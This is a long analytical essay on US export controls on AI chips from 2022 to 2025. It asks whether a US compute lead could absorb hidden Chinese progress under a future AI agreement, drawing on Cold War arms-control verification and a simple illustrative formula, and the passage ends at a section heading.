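# US chip export controls as a way to keep a lead that can absorb hidden Chinese gains in AI

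## The chip controls of 2022 to 2025 and the lead they were meant to protect

United States export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips bar or limit the sale to China of the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems, and of the memory and machinery used to make those processors. The US Commerce Department issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022, widened it in 2023 and 2024, and tried to extend it to most of the world in January 2025. Three weeks before the first set, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser to President Joe Biden, said that in certain technologies the country must maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

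That ambition matters for a problem Sullivan did not raise. If the United States and China agreed to limit how far and how fast each develops AI, each would worry that the other was secretly cheating. A government with a large lead might tolerate some hidden progress, expecting its rival to still be behind when the cheating came to light. But a government that sees its rival trying to stay as far ahead as possible has a reason to cheat and to build its own chips, which outsiders find harder to count than imported ones. The same controls could have both effects, and much depends on what Washington restricted and why.

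### Compute and the few firms that supply it

Compute is the specialised computing power available for training and running AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its predictions improve. This mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of chips can do in parallel if the links between them are fast enough. Around 2020, researchers found that the prediction error of language models falls predictably as developers increase compute, data and model size together. Since then, the leading companies have improved their models partly by buying more chips. Better algorithms also help because they get the same result from less compute. Companies also use many of their chips to run experiments and serve customers.

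Unlike algorithms and data, which spread as ideas and files, chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power, and a customs officer can in principle stop them. This is why a government that wants to slow a rival's AI restricts its access to chips, and why chips are an obvious thing to count under any agreement to limit AI.

AI chips differ so much that comparing stocks of them requires a common unit. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power as a given stock. The H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its predecessor, the A100, performs 312 trillion, so 1,000 A100s equal roughly 315 H100e. The unit does not account for memory, the speed of the links between chips or the quality of the software, so two stocks with the same H100e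 figure may differ a lot in what their owners can do with them. A compute lead is the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's. It can refer to the stock each side holds or to what each side adds in a year, and the two ratios can be very different.

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Nvidia also dominated the Chinese market before the controls. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a Fubon Securities estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Part of the reason is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Customers who leave Nvidia also have to give up CUDA and solve again many hard software problems that it already solves for free.

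An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. A processor that multiplies numbers faster than its memory can deliver them is idle much of the time, so HBM often limits the speed of the whole package. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it.

The controls also cover the equipment needed to manufacture advanced chips. The best-known machines are lithography tools, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the tools that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. American firms hold strong positions in most other kinds of equipment. According to CSIS, the October 2022 policy rests on four areas of American strength: AI chip designs, chip design software,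 chip-making equipment, and the components inside that equipment. CSIS rates the American lead in components as by far the most durable of the four, because a country cut off from them would have to repeat some seven decades of accumulated engineering. Factories also depend on the equipment supplier's engineers to find faults and replace parts, so a government that can order those engineers home has leverage over machines sold years ago.

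### From the sliding scale to the largest possible lead

The United States had restricted technology exports to its rivals long before AI mattered. In 1949 it and its Western European allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep goods of military value from the Soviet bloc and, soon after, from communist China. The members agreed on common lists of restricted goods without a treaty, and each enforced the lists under its own law.

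CoCom's members also revised the lists as technology aged. An embargo on a computer that Soviet engineers could already build cost Western firms sales without protecting the West's lead, so the members released older models and held back newer ones. This preserved a lead of some years as the frontier advanced. CoCom dissolved in 1994, but the United States continued the practice in its trade with China. In 1996 American firms could sell civilian buyers in China computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations a second without an individual licence. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million. In chip-making, according to CSIS, the traditional aim was to stay two "nodes", or generations of manufacturing process, ahead of China.

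Sullivan announced the end of this approach on 16 September 2022, in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private group that works on technology and national security. According to the text published by the White House, he called the old policy a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", and said the strategic environment no longer allowed it. He said some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, were so foundational that the lead had to be as large as possible. He described computing, biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers" for everything else, and said the United States faced a competitor willing to devote nearly limitless resources to overtaking it.

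Sullivan also drew a lesson from Russia. After it invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies cut off its chip supply so thoroughly that, by his account, its military equipment ran on chips from dishwashers. Export controls had until then served mainly to prevent transfers, but Sullivan now thought they could be "a new strategic asset" that imposed costs on an adversary and wore down its abilities over time.

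Sullivan's speech gives no figure for the lead and no point at which it would be large enough. Officials can check whether they have met a sliding scale's target, but "as large as possible" sets no target, which makes the policy hard to judge on its own terms. Sullivan also did not specify whether he meant a ratio of compute, a number of manufacturing generations, or a capability lead, which is the number of months by which the rival's best models trail the leader's.

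### October 2022: chips, supercomputers and factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule that followed. Until then Washington had mostly restricted particular buyers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, direct sales ended, but shell companies kept buying for the university, and its newer supercomputers still ran on the banned chips. BIS likewise said that existing restrictions on Americans helping foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if they knew of the forbidden use, and that this was hard to know under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research to the armed forces.

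So BIS stopped asking who the buyer was and set its limits by performance and by country. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) the main lines are these:

- For chips, two conditions together. The chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, comes to 4,800 or more. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers sits exactly on the line.
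- For chip factories in China, any one of three signs of advanced production: logic chips (processors) at the 16/14-nanometre node or finer, or with non-planar transistors; flash storage memory of 128 layers or more; or DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or finer.
- For supercomputers, 100 quadrillion operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 quadrillion in 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet.

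Exports to China above these lines needed a licence, and BIS would review applications with a "presumption of denial". But it would judge applications case by case for factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. Americans also needed a licence to ship or service equipment for the advanced factories, even if the equipment was foreign and otherwise outside US law.

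The rule also reached abroad through the "foreign direct product" doctrine, which puts a foreign-made item under US export law if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC could no longer make a chip above the threshold for a Chinese designer without American permission.

CSIS explains the requirement of a fast link between chips as an attempt to restrict the chips that data centres wire together to train large models, without restricting powerful chips that work on their own, such as those in game consoles.

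BIS justified all this more narrowly than Sullivan had. It cited nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making and mass surveillance, and it noted China's declared intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its stated aim was to limit China's AI and supercomputing for uses contrary to American security. In practice the rule could not separate those uses from any others, so it limited Chinese compute in general. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had reached mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel, and the new rule cut that production line off from American equipment, even older and simpler tools. CSIS read this as an attempt to push China's chip industry below the level it had already reached, which no version of the sliding scale had tried.

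The chip threshold puts Sullivan's phrase into practice because it is fixed at 4,800. Under the old policy, officials would have raised it as the frontier moved. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, scores 4,992, just above the threshold. The H100 scores about 15,800, and the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, about 40,000. The best chip on the market thus went from 1.04 times the limit to more than eight times the limit in four years, without any action by officials. But this lead is per chip, and a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which takes more electricity and creates engineering problems.

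### October 2023: closing the routes around the threshold

Within months, Nvidia lawfully avoided the 2022 threshold by reducing the speed of the link between chips to 400 gigabytes a second. It sold the modified A100 and H100 in China as the A800 and H800, with the same processing speed on 16-bit numbers. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones.

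To fix this, BIS dropped the test of link speed. It kept the 4,800 threshold but renamed the measure "total processing performance", and it added "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The top tier covered any chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and any chip with at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

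| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | licence needed | licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | free to sell | licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | licence needed | licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | free to sell | licence needed |

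The density test counters an obvious way around the 4,800 threshold. A designer could split a forbidden chip into three small ones that score 1,600 each, and a customer who bought all three would have the same computing power. The test requires a licence for a chip that scores 1,600 if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less (1,600 divided by 5.92). To avoid needing a licence, the designer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes the chip worse and more expensive.

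BIS also created a second, lower tier for chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800 at lower densities, or at least 1,600 at a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Companies had to notify BIS before selling these chips to China, and the government had 25 days to object. The rule did not cover consumer chips, such as gaming graphics cards, that scored under 4,800. Nvidia later designed the H20 to fall just below even the lower tier, and its sale to China became a separate dispute.

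BIS had also seen reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres abroad. It therefore extended the licence requirement to a few dozen more countries, several of them in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Other buyers in the newly covered countries could generally expect approval. A Chinese company could still rent time on restricted chips in someone else's data centre outside China, a practice known as remote access. BIS did not forbid this in 2023, but asked cloud companies for comments on whether they should have to check who their customers were.

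The stated purpose had shifted a little since the year before. BIS now named large, general-purpose AI models as a concern in their own right, because they could improve weapons design and speed up military decisions. It also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. BIS thus justified the controls by both a specific worry about Chinese weapons and a general wish to stay ahead.

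On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a companion rule on chipmaking equipment, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

BIS told companies that had asked for more warning that if it had delayed the 2022 rule by six months, Chinese buyers would have used the time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts. CSIS reported in 2022 that Chinese firms, expecting wider controls, were already buying equipment far in excess of expected demand, and the A800 and H800 chips stayed on sale for most of a year. Export controls restrict new purchases but don't remove what buyers already own. After a new rule, a compute lead measured in yearly additions can therefore widen quickly, while the lead in total stock changes much more slowly.

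### December 2024: memory and machines

By 2024 the most promising way for China to get more AI chips was to make them. A Chinese firm could design a processor, have SMIC manufacture it, and attach high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea, because neither of the earlier chip rules had restricted HBM exported without a processor. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which restricted HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that threshold.

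The package covered chip-making equipment as well as HBM, along with related software and technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, counts eight new and eight revised entries on the list of controlled goods. Another law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), counts 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool. BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that exporters need a licence to supply.

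Under the earlier equipment controls, a Chinese factory could still replace an American machine with a comparable one from another country. Two new foreign direct product rules brought more of that foreign equipment under US law, though BIS exempted allied countries with comparable controls of their own, including Japan and the Netherlands.

The stated aim, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, was to "further impair" China's capability to produce advanced chips for weapons, AI and advanced computing. That is a very different aim from staying a couple of generations ahead. It also reflects a shift in policy, since most commentators in 2022 focused on the sale of finished chips, but two years later BIS was putting more of its effort into limiting China's ability to make them.

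### January 2025: the rule that lasted four months

On 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the broadest rule of the series, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to export controlled chips to China and a few dozen other countries. Most buyers in other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, could buy the chips without one, and a reseller could then send them on to China. The new rule closed this gap by requiring a licence worldwide, with exceptions that depended on who was buying and where, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes.

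Broadly, eighteen close allies and partners could go on buying freely, China and other countries under arms embargo remained shut out, and all other countries got a quota. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts the cap at 50,000 chips per country for buyers without special approval, which a country could double through an agreement with Washington. BIS wrote the quota as 790 million points of total processing performance. The H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota equals about 50,000 H100e, and the rule in effect used the same unit that analysts use to compare chip stocks.

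The rule also required a BIS licence to export the weights, or trained internal numbers, of the most capable models whose developers keep them private. The threshold was 10^26 operations in training, which 3,200 H100s would perform in a year if they ran nonstop at full theoretical speed. Whoever steals or receives the weights can skip the training, so a lead in chips counts for less. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* page gave the rule's purpose as secure ecosystems for the "responsible diffusion and use of AI".

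Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. On 12 May the Commerce Department, now under President Donald Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials objected that it burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. The chip thresholds of 2023 and the memory and equipment controls of 2024 stayed in force, but the attempt to control China's supply by controlling the whole world's ended.

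### What "cheating" means

The debate about all this tends to use one word, cheating, for conduct of quite different kinds.

One kind is evasion of American export law. A shell company buys processors for a military university, or a trader in a third country receives H100s and ships them on under a false label. The United States made this law alone and applied it abroad through the foreign direct product rule. China never agreed to it and challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. A Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip may be breaking American law without breaking any promise its government has made.

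The other kind is breach of an agreement, in which a government accepts limits on AI development and then secretly exceeds them. People who ask whether a large lead makes cheating tolerable have this kind in mind. There is no direct evidence about it, because the United States and China have no such agreement as of December 2026.

Much of what critics complain about was legal at the time, such as when Chinese companies bought A800s, stockpiled equipment ahead of a new rule or rented chips abroad.

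Evidence of evasion is therefore probably a decent guide to China's ability to cheat on an agreement, but a much poorer guide to its willingness. If traders can move large numbers of chips for a year without American officials noticing, anyone monitoring an agreement might also struggle to count chips, and a violation might go unseen for a long time. Smuggling under the current rules could overstate how much China would cheat, since a government has less reason to make its companies obey a foreign law than to keep its own promises, and an agreement would presumably give China something it wanted in return. Smuggling could also understate the problem, since private smugglers work for profit and get caught, while a state hiding a programme could use its own secrecy laws and chips from its own factories, which no foreign exporter handles.

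During the Cold War, the Soviet Union evaded export controls, broke one arms treaty and complied with another. In the early 1980s it bought advanced milling machines from the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine, with control equipment from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, and American officials believed that the machines helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The sales violated CoCom rules, but the Soviet Union was not a member of CoCom and had not promised to follow them. It did promise to give up biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which included on-site inspections, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. An observer in 1987 who knew only about the milling machines could not have predicted which of the two treaties Moscow would honour.

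## The case that a large lead makes undetected cheating tolerable

The Soviet Union did not fully honour even the missile treaty. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, Soviet missiles that the treaty had outlawed, and American officials learned that Moscow had passed such missiles to three of its allies. David Hafemeister, who worked on arms treaties for the Senate at the time, gives the number as 72 in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005). Moscow replied that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. Washington concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the treaty's rules on elimination, but did fairly little in response. Officials kept pressing for the missiles' destruction but told the Senate that they would not hold up the next arms treaty over them.

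The 72 Soviet missiles that inspectors had not found equaled about 4 percent of the number the Soviet Union had destroyed under the INF Treaty by mid-1991, and the American government still judged that the treaty had made the West safer. The same reasoning could apply to limits on AI if one country is far enough ahead.

### When a violation counts

Washington could be relaxed about undetected cheating because of the test it used to judge whether a treaty was verifiable. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator under President Ronald Reagan, described the test at the 1988 Senate hearings on the missile treaty. If the other side went beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", he said, the United States "would be able to detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". The Arms Control Association, a Washington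 group that promotes arms agreements, quotes the same definition. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) says more plainly that monitoring must catch cheating early enough to do something about it before the cheater gains a strategic advantage.

Nitze was defining "effective" verification, which *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011) distinguishes from the older American standard of "adequate" verification. In the 1970s officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. Reagan's officials thought this too lax. They believed the Soviets would also commit harmless violations, and that tolerating these would hurt the United States politically. In practice, according to Woolf, the two standards were much the same once officials had a treaty to defend, and Nitze himself promised the Senate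 "high confidence, not perfect confidence". In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a demand that monitoring also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate danger. Adequate verification does not require this, so inspectors may miss small violations as long as they catch significant ones in time.

At the Senate hearings, a rough estimate of how many hidden SS-20s would be significant was about 50. The SS-20 was the missile that most worried Western Europe, and the Soviet Union went on to destroy 654 of them. How much cheating is significant depends heavily on what both sides already have. For a country that has nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association judges significance by what cheating would add to its existing forces. Supporters of New START, the American-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, used this argument, as in The Moscow Times' *Close the Verification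 Gap*. The treaty left each side 1,550 warheads, enough to retaliate even if the other secretly deployed hundreds more. If both countries had promised to keep no warheads, a few dozen hidden ones could decide a war.

The United States took this reasoning furthest in the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited it and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012 and contained no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty. He also said that the United States no longer sized its forces against Russia's. Woolf points out that a Russian violation would therefore have given the United States no reason to respond.

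This tradition is in some tension with Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible". In a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass traced the dispute over verification to a disagreement about military doctrine. People who accepted adequate verification thought that small changes in the military balance did not matter when levels were already high. People who demanded more saw value in even a marginal superiority. A government that wants the largest possible lead seems to belong with the second group, and it will find it hard to argue that small losses to cheating are unimportant. It could reply that a bigger lead is always welcome but that only falling below some minimum would be a disaster, though inspectors could apply that standard only if somebody specified the minimum.

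### Amodei's margin

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, came close to naming one in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Shortly before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with R1, a strong and cheap model.

Amodei worried that if the two countries were nearly level, each would have good economic and military reasons to keep developing the technology, however dangerous it became. Opponents of American safety laws say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". He proposed to "create a margin between us and China". If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that making its systems safe and still be in front.

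A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up leaves less time for caution, so Amodei favoured slowing the rival with export controls. He was not confident about any of this and said it "may be futile".

Amodei was describing a race without an agreement. He doubted that much would come of talks with Beijing, and guessed that a treaty might make things 10 percent safer. But a lead would help an agreement in the same way, because hidden Chinese progress also uses up months of lead. Each month can be used only once, though. Suppose the United States is 24 months ahead, spends six of them on safety, and needs the equivalent of another 12 after proof of cheating arrives to agree on a response and restart its own development. It can then absorb six months of hidden progress.

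Amodei also thought the lead had to last only through a critical period, which he expected to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He conceded that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up, but over 10 to 15 years.

### How long inspectors would have

A simple calculation shows how a compute lead might buy time for inspectors. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a published model, and it needs four quantities:

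- *k*, the compute lead, as a ratio of stocks. At *k* = 10 the leader has ten times the rival's compute.
- *d*, the hidden share, the fraction of the rival's compute that the other side cannot locate or count.
- *a*, the responsiveness of progress to compute. At *a* = 1 twice the compute gives twice the speed. At *a* = 0.5 it takes four times the compute to double the speed.
- *m*, the margin, in months of progress at the leader's full pace.

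The rival's whole stock is 1/*k* of the leader's, so a covert project that uses the hidden share has *d*/*k* of the leader's compute. Its speed, compared with the leader at full pace, is (*d*/*k*)^*a*. After *T* months it has made *T* × (*d*/*k*)^*a* months' worth of progress. Setting that equal to the margin gives the time inspectors have before the covert gain becomes significant in Nitze's sense:

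*T* = *m* × (*k*/*d*)^*a*

With a margin of six months, a hidden share of a tenth and *a* = 0.5, the covert project runs at about a third of the leader's speed if the two sides have equal compute, and inspectors have 19 months to detect it. If the leader has ten times as much compute, the project runs at a tenth of the leader's speed and inspectors have 60 months. Sixty months from Amodei's interview is 2030, the end of his critical period.

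The table shows how this changes with less responsive progress and a larger hidden share.

| Compute lead (*k*) | Hidden share (*d*) | Months at *a* = 0.5 | Months at *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one tenth | 19 | 12 |
| 10 | one tenth | 60 | 24 |
| 1 | one third | 10 | 8 |
| 10 | one third | 33 | 17 |

The result depends mostly on the exponent *a*. At 0.5, a tenfold lead gives inspectors roughly three times as long, and at 0.3 only twice as long. Nobody has measured *a* directly, since that would take two otherwise identical research programmes with different amounts of compute. People who think progress comes mostly from clever ideas will prefer a low value, which implies that a compute lead adds little time, while those who think researchers mostly wait for chips to run their experiments will prefer a high one.

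The hidden share may also be more than a tenth. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Beijing could declare smuggled chips under an agreement, so they would not necessarily be hidden, but Chinese-made chips could be hidden too. The time depends on *k* divided by *d*, so inspectors gain nothing if the lead and the hidden share both grow tenfold.

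The calculation overstates the leader's advantage in other ways. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, whereas a covert project could put everything into research. If only half the leader's compute goes to research, the 60 months fall to 42. The formula also leaves out cheating in data centres that inspectors know about, where a rival could run forbidden work on declared chips. It assumes that the project learns nothing from the leader through published papers, stolen models or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It also holds everything constant for 60 months, although the controls, which began in October 2022, are not yet that old. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, six months of progress could become much larger than it is now.

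### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, has worked on the same problem with more specific numbers. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down. Their deal delays from 2030 to 2040 the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything.

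In one branch of the scenario, China runs a secret project anyway, with about 500,000 H100e. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. One of the writers told a reader that the project moves so slowly because compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it.

The plan is also designed to get most of the AI progress it permits from additional chips. Regulators would hold back new algorithms, because those spread to covert projects and chips do not. This is an unusual use of a compute lead, since everyone who keeps the agreement, including Chinese companies, shares the lead over covert projects.

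The 500,000 could come from chips that Beijing began diverting before the deal. A reader's comment on the group's follow-up post, *Additional Research for Plan A*, quotes an estimate from its supplement on covert projects. If Beijing started a year before the deal, and both it and Washington carried out their plans competently, the secret project could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for the chance that somebody finds the project. The post says that team members had different intuitions about this and remain substantially uncertain.

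The formula gives a rough estimate of how fast such a project could advance. Compared with 100 million H100e of research compute, a project with 500,000 would have 1/200 as much. At *a* = 0.5, it would need 14 months to make one month of progress at full pace, so a six-month margin would last about seven years. At *a* = 0.3, the margin would last about two and a half years. If the project had 1.5 million H100e, the margin would last about four years at *a* = 0.5 and 21 months at *a* = 0.3. These figures overstate the leader's advantage, because no single country would own all 100 million.

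Since the slowdown in the scenario runs through the 2030s, even the slowest of these projects would outlast a six-month margin, so the plan still needs inspectors to find them. The writers think inspectors would very likely find a project of that size. They are more certain that by 2040 better technology, such as lie detectors and ways to inspect AI systems without exposing their secrets, would make them very confident that no covert project existed.

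Some readers objected that comparing a secret project with the rest of the world understates the danger. One started from the median of 1.5 million H100e and an estimate that a human brain needs about a petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second), which is roughly what one H100 provides. By that reasoning, a secret project could run over a million simulated minds, even if its compute were small compared with the legal industry's. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write the software. But the underlying point seems right, because the formula measures relative position and some dangerous abilities may need only a fixed amount of compute. At full theoretical speed, 500,000 H100s would reach the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over two days.

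Another reader worried about a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware would be enough for superhuman AI. In that case *a* would be close to zero and no lead in chips would help. The writers reply that their plan includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and they give little weight to the possibility of a breakthrough by a small group without much compute.

### When the rival lawfully catches up

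An agreement might cap capability at the level of today's best model. China could then legally develop a model as good as the best American one, and sooner or later it probably would. A reader of *AI 2040* complained that a pause would use up the entire American lead in this way. The capability lead would indeed disappear without any violation, and after that even a small covert gain would put China in front.

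A ceiling on capability need not end the compute lead, since both sides can still own chips, and the leader could use its larger stock to respond once it found a violation. Suppose inspectors find that the rival is six months past the ceiling. The leader resumes work at full speed, and the rival stops hiding and races with all its compute. With a tenfold compute lead (*k* = 10) and *a* = 0.5, the rival moves at about a third of the leader's pace, and the leader draws level in about nine months. At *a* = 0.3 it takes 12. With only a twofold lead it takes between 20 and 32 months, and with equal compute the leader never catches up. The margin here is how far the leader can tolerate falling behind for a while, rather than the size of its head start.

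American officials have relied on a similar capacity before. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, quotes the State Department's argument to the Senate that Russia would gain little by cheating on New START because the United States would "retain the ability to upload large numbers of additional nuclear warheads". It could add stored warheads to missiles and bombers that were not fully loaded. The stored warheads could discourage cheating without being on alert.

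Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI progress could accelerate, has criticised this side of Plan A. The plan lets the world build a great deal of compute but forbids its use for the most dangerous research. Davidson calls this compute "dry tinder", because companies and governments could quickly turn all of it to the forbidden work if the agreement broke down. The chips that let the leader respond to cheating would therefore also make a collapse of the agreement more explosive. Limiting compute itself would remove this risk, and the AI Futures Project concedes that such a limit would also be easier to enforce. But the leader would lose much of its capacity to respond to cheating.

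A large compute lead gives a government the means to respond to cheating, but the government must also decide to use them. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft 2014), a review by a veteran of the field, concludes that responding to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. According to Woolf, critics of the Cold War treaties feared that even if the United States detected Soviet violations, it would lack either the means or the political will to respond.

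A large lead may weaken the will to respond to cheating, because it makes each violation look tolerable. Dodge complains that Russia broke several provisions of New START for years, and the central limits for at least some of that time, without the State Department announcing a significant violation. The remedy would be to agree beforehand on how much hidden compute calls for which response. Baker's requirement to watch for patterns of marginal violations would also help.

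### Why a large lead pushes a cheater towards large violations

So far the hidden share has been fixed, but a government considering cheating can choose how much to hide. Suppose it wants to make six months' worth of forbidden progress within two years. It would have to run at a quarter of the leader's full speed, which at *a* = 0.5 takes about 6 percent of the leader's compute. A rival with as much compute as the leader would need to hide 6 percent of its stock, while a rival with a tenth as much would need to hide more than 60 percent. If the weaker rival hid only 6 percent of its stock, it would gain less than two months over the two years, which would hardly be worth the risk of exposure.

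A large lead should make a violation easier to notice, though the reason partly depends on how the lead came about. If the leader has bought more chips, a cheater must hide more of them to keep up. If export controls have reduced the rival's stock, the rival must still hide the same number, but out of a much smaller total, and supplying the secret project would leave its companies short of compute.

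A larger violation also gives inspectors more chances to find something. Suppose each inspection flight has a one in 5,000 chance of spotting any particular hidden missile launcher. After 230 flights, inspectors would have about a 90 percent chance of having seen at least one of 50 hidden launchers, but only a 20 percent chance of having seen one of five. Data centres differ from launchers because a cheater can put a hundred thousand chips in a single building, but that building needs a lot of power and cooling, and more people know about it. Woolf adds that hiding a weapon requires special facilities, which increase the expense and can leave the cheater less confident that the weapon will work.

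Amodei relied on the same difference in size when he defended export controls. He told ChinaTalk that controls were never going to keep a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and thought DeepSeek probably had about 50,000. He thought controls could keep a company from getting a million, because that would mean tens of billions of dollars in trade, perhaps close to a hundred billion. Epoch AI's estimates are less reassuring. The upper end of its range for smuggling through 2025 is 1.6 million H100e, while indictments and press reports account for fewer than 300,000. That upper figure may mean fewer than a million physical chips, since the newest chips count for more than one H100e each, but a total of that size could apparently have built up through many small shipments without anyone stopping it.

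The argument is also much weaker if progress responds less to compute. At *a* = 0.3, a project needs only 1 percent of the leader's compute to progress a quarter as fast. A rival facing a tenfold lead could do that by hiding a tenth of its stock, which might well go unnoticed.

Under New START, the United States and Russia each had enough surviving warheads to tolerate some cheating by the other, but a compute lead would let only the leading country do so. If the United States has ten times China's compute, a hidden tenth of the American stock equals everything China has. Washington could then accept fairly loose monitoring of China, but Beijing, already behind, would need nearly perfect monitoring of the United States.

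## The case that seeking a lead provokes cheating and home-made chips

Critics of the controls think that pursuing a large lead makes an agreement hard for Beijing to accept and also makes China more likely to cheat, so that Washington creates some of the danger the lead is supposed to absorb.

The argument runs in steps:

1. The United States tells China that it wants the largest possible lead and names no point at which it would stop.
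2. Chinese leaders conclude that they will get no fair terms later, when the gap is wider.
3. An agreement to limit AI is therefore worth less to them, and a hidden programme is worth more, because it offers a way out of permanent inferiority.
4. Dependence on foreign chips becomes a danger that they try to end at almost any cost.
5. Chinese factories then make chips that no foreign exporter has counted, and a hidden programme can use them.

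China could also build its own chips without intending to cheat, or cheat using smuggled chips, so parts of the argument can be right even if the whole is not.

### How protection looks from the other side

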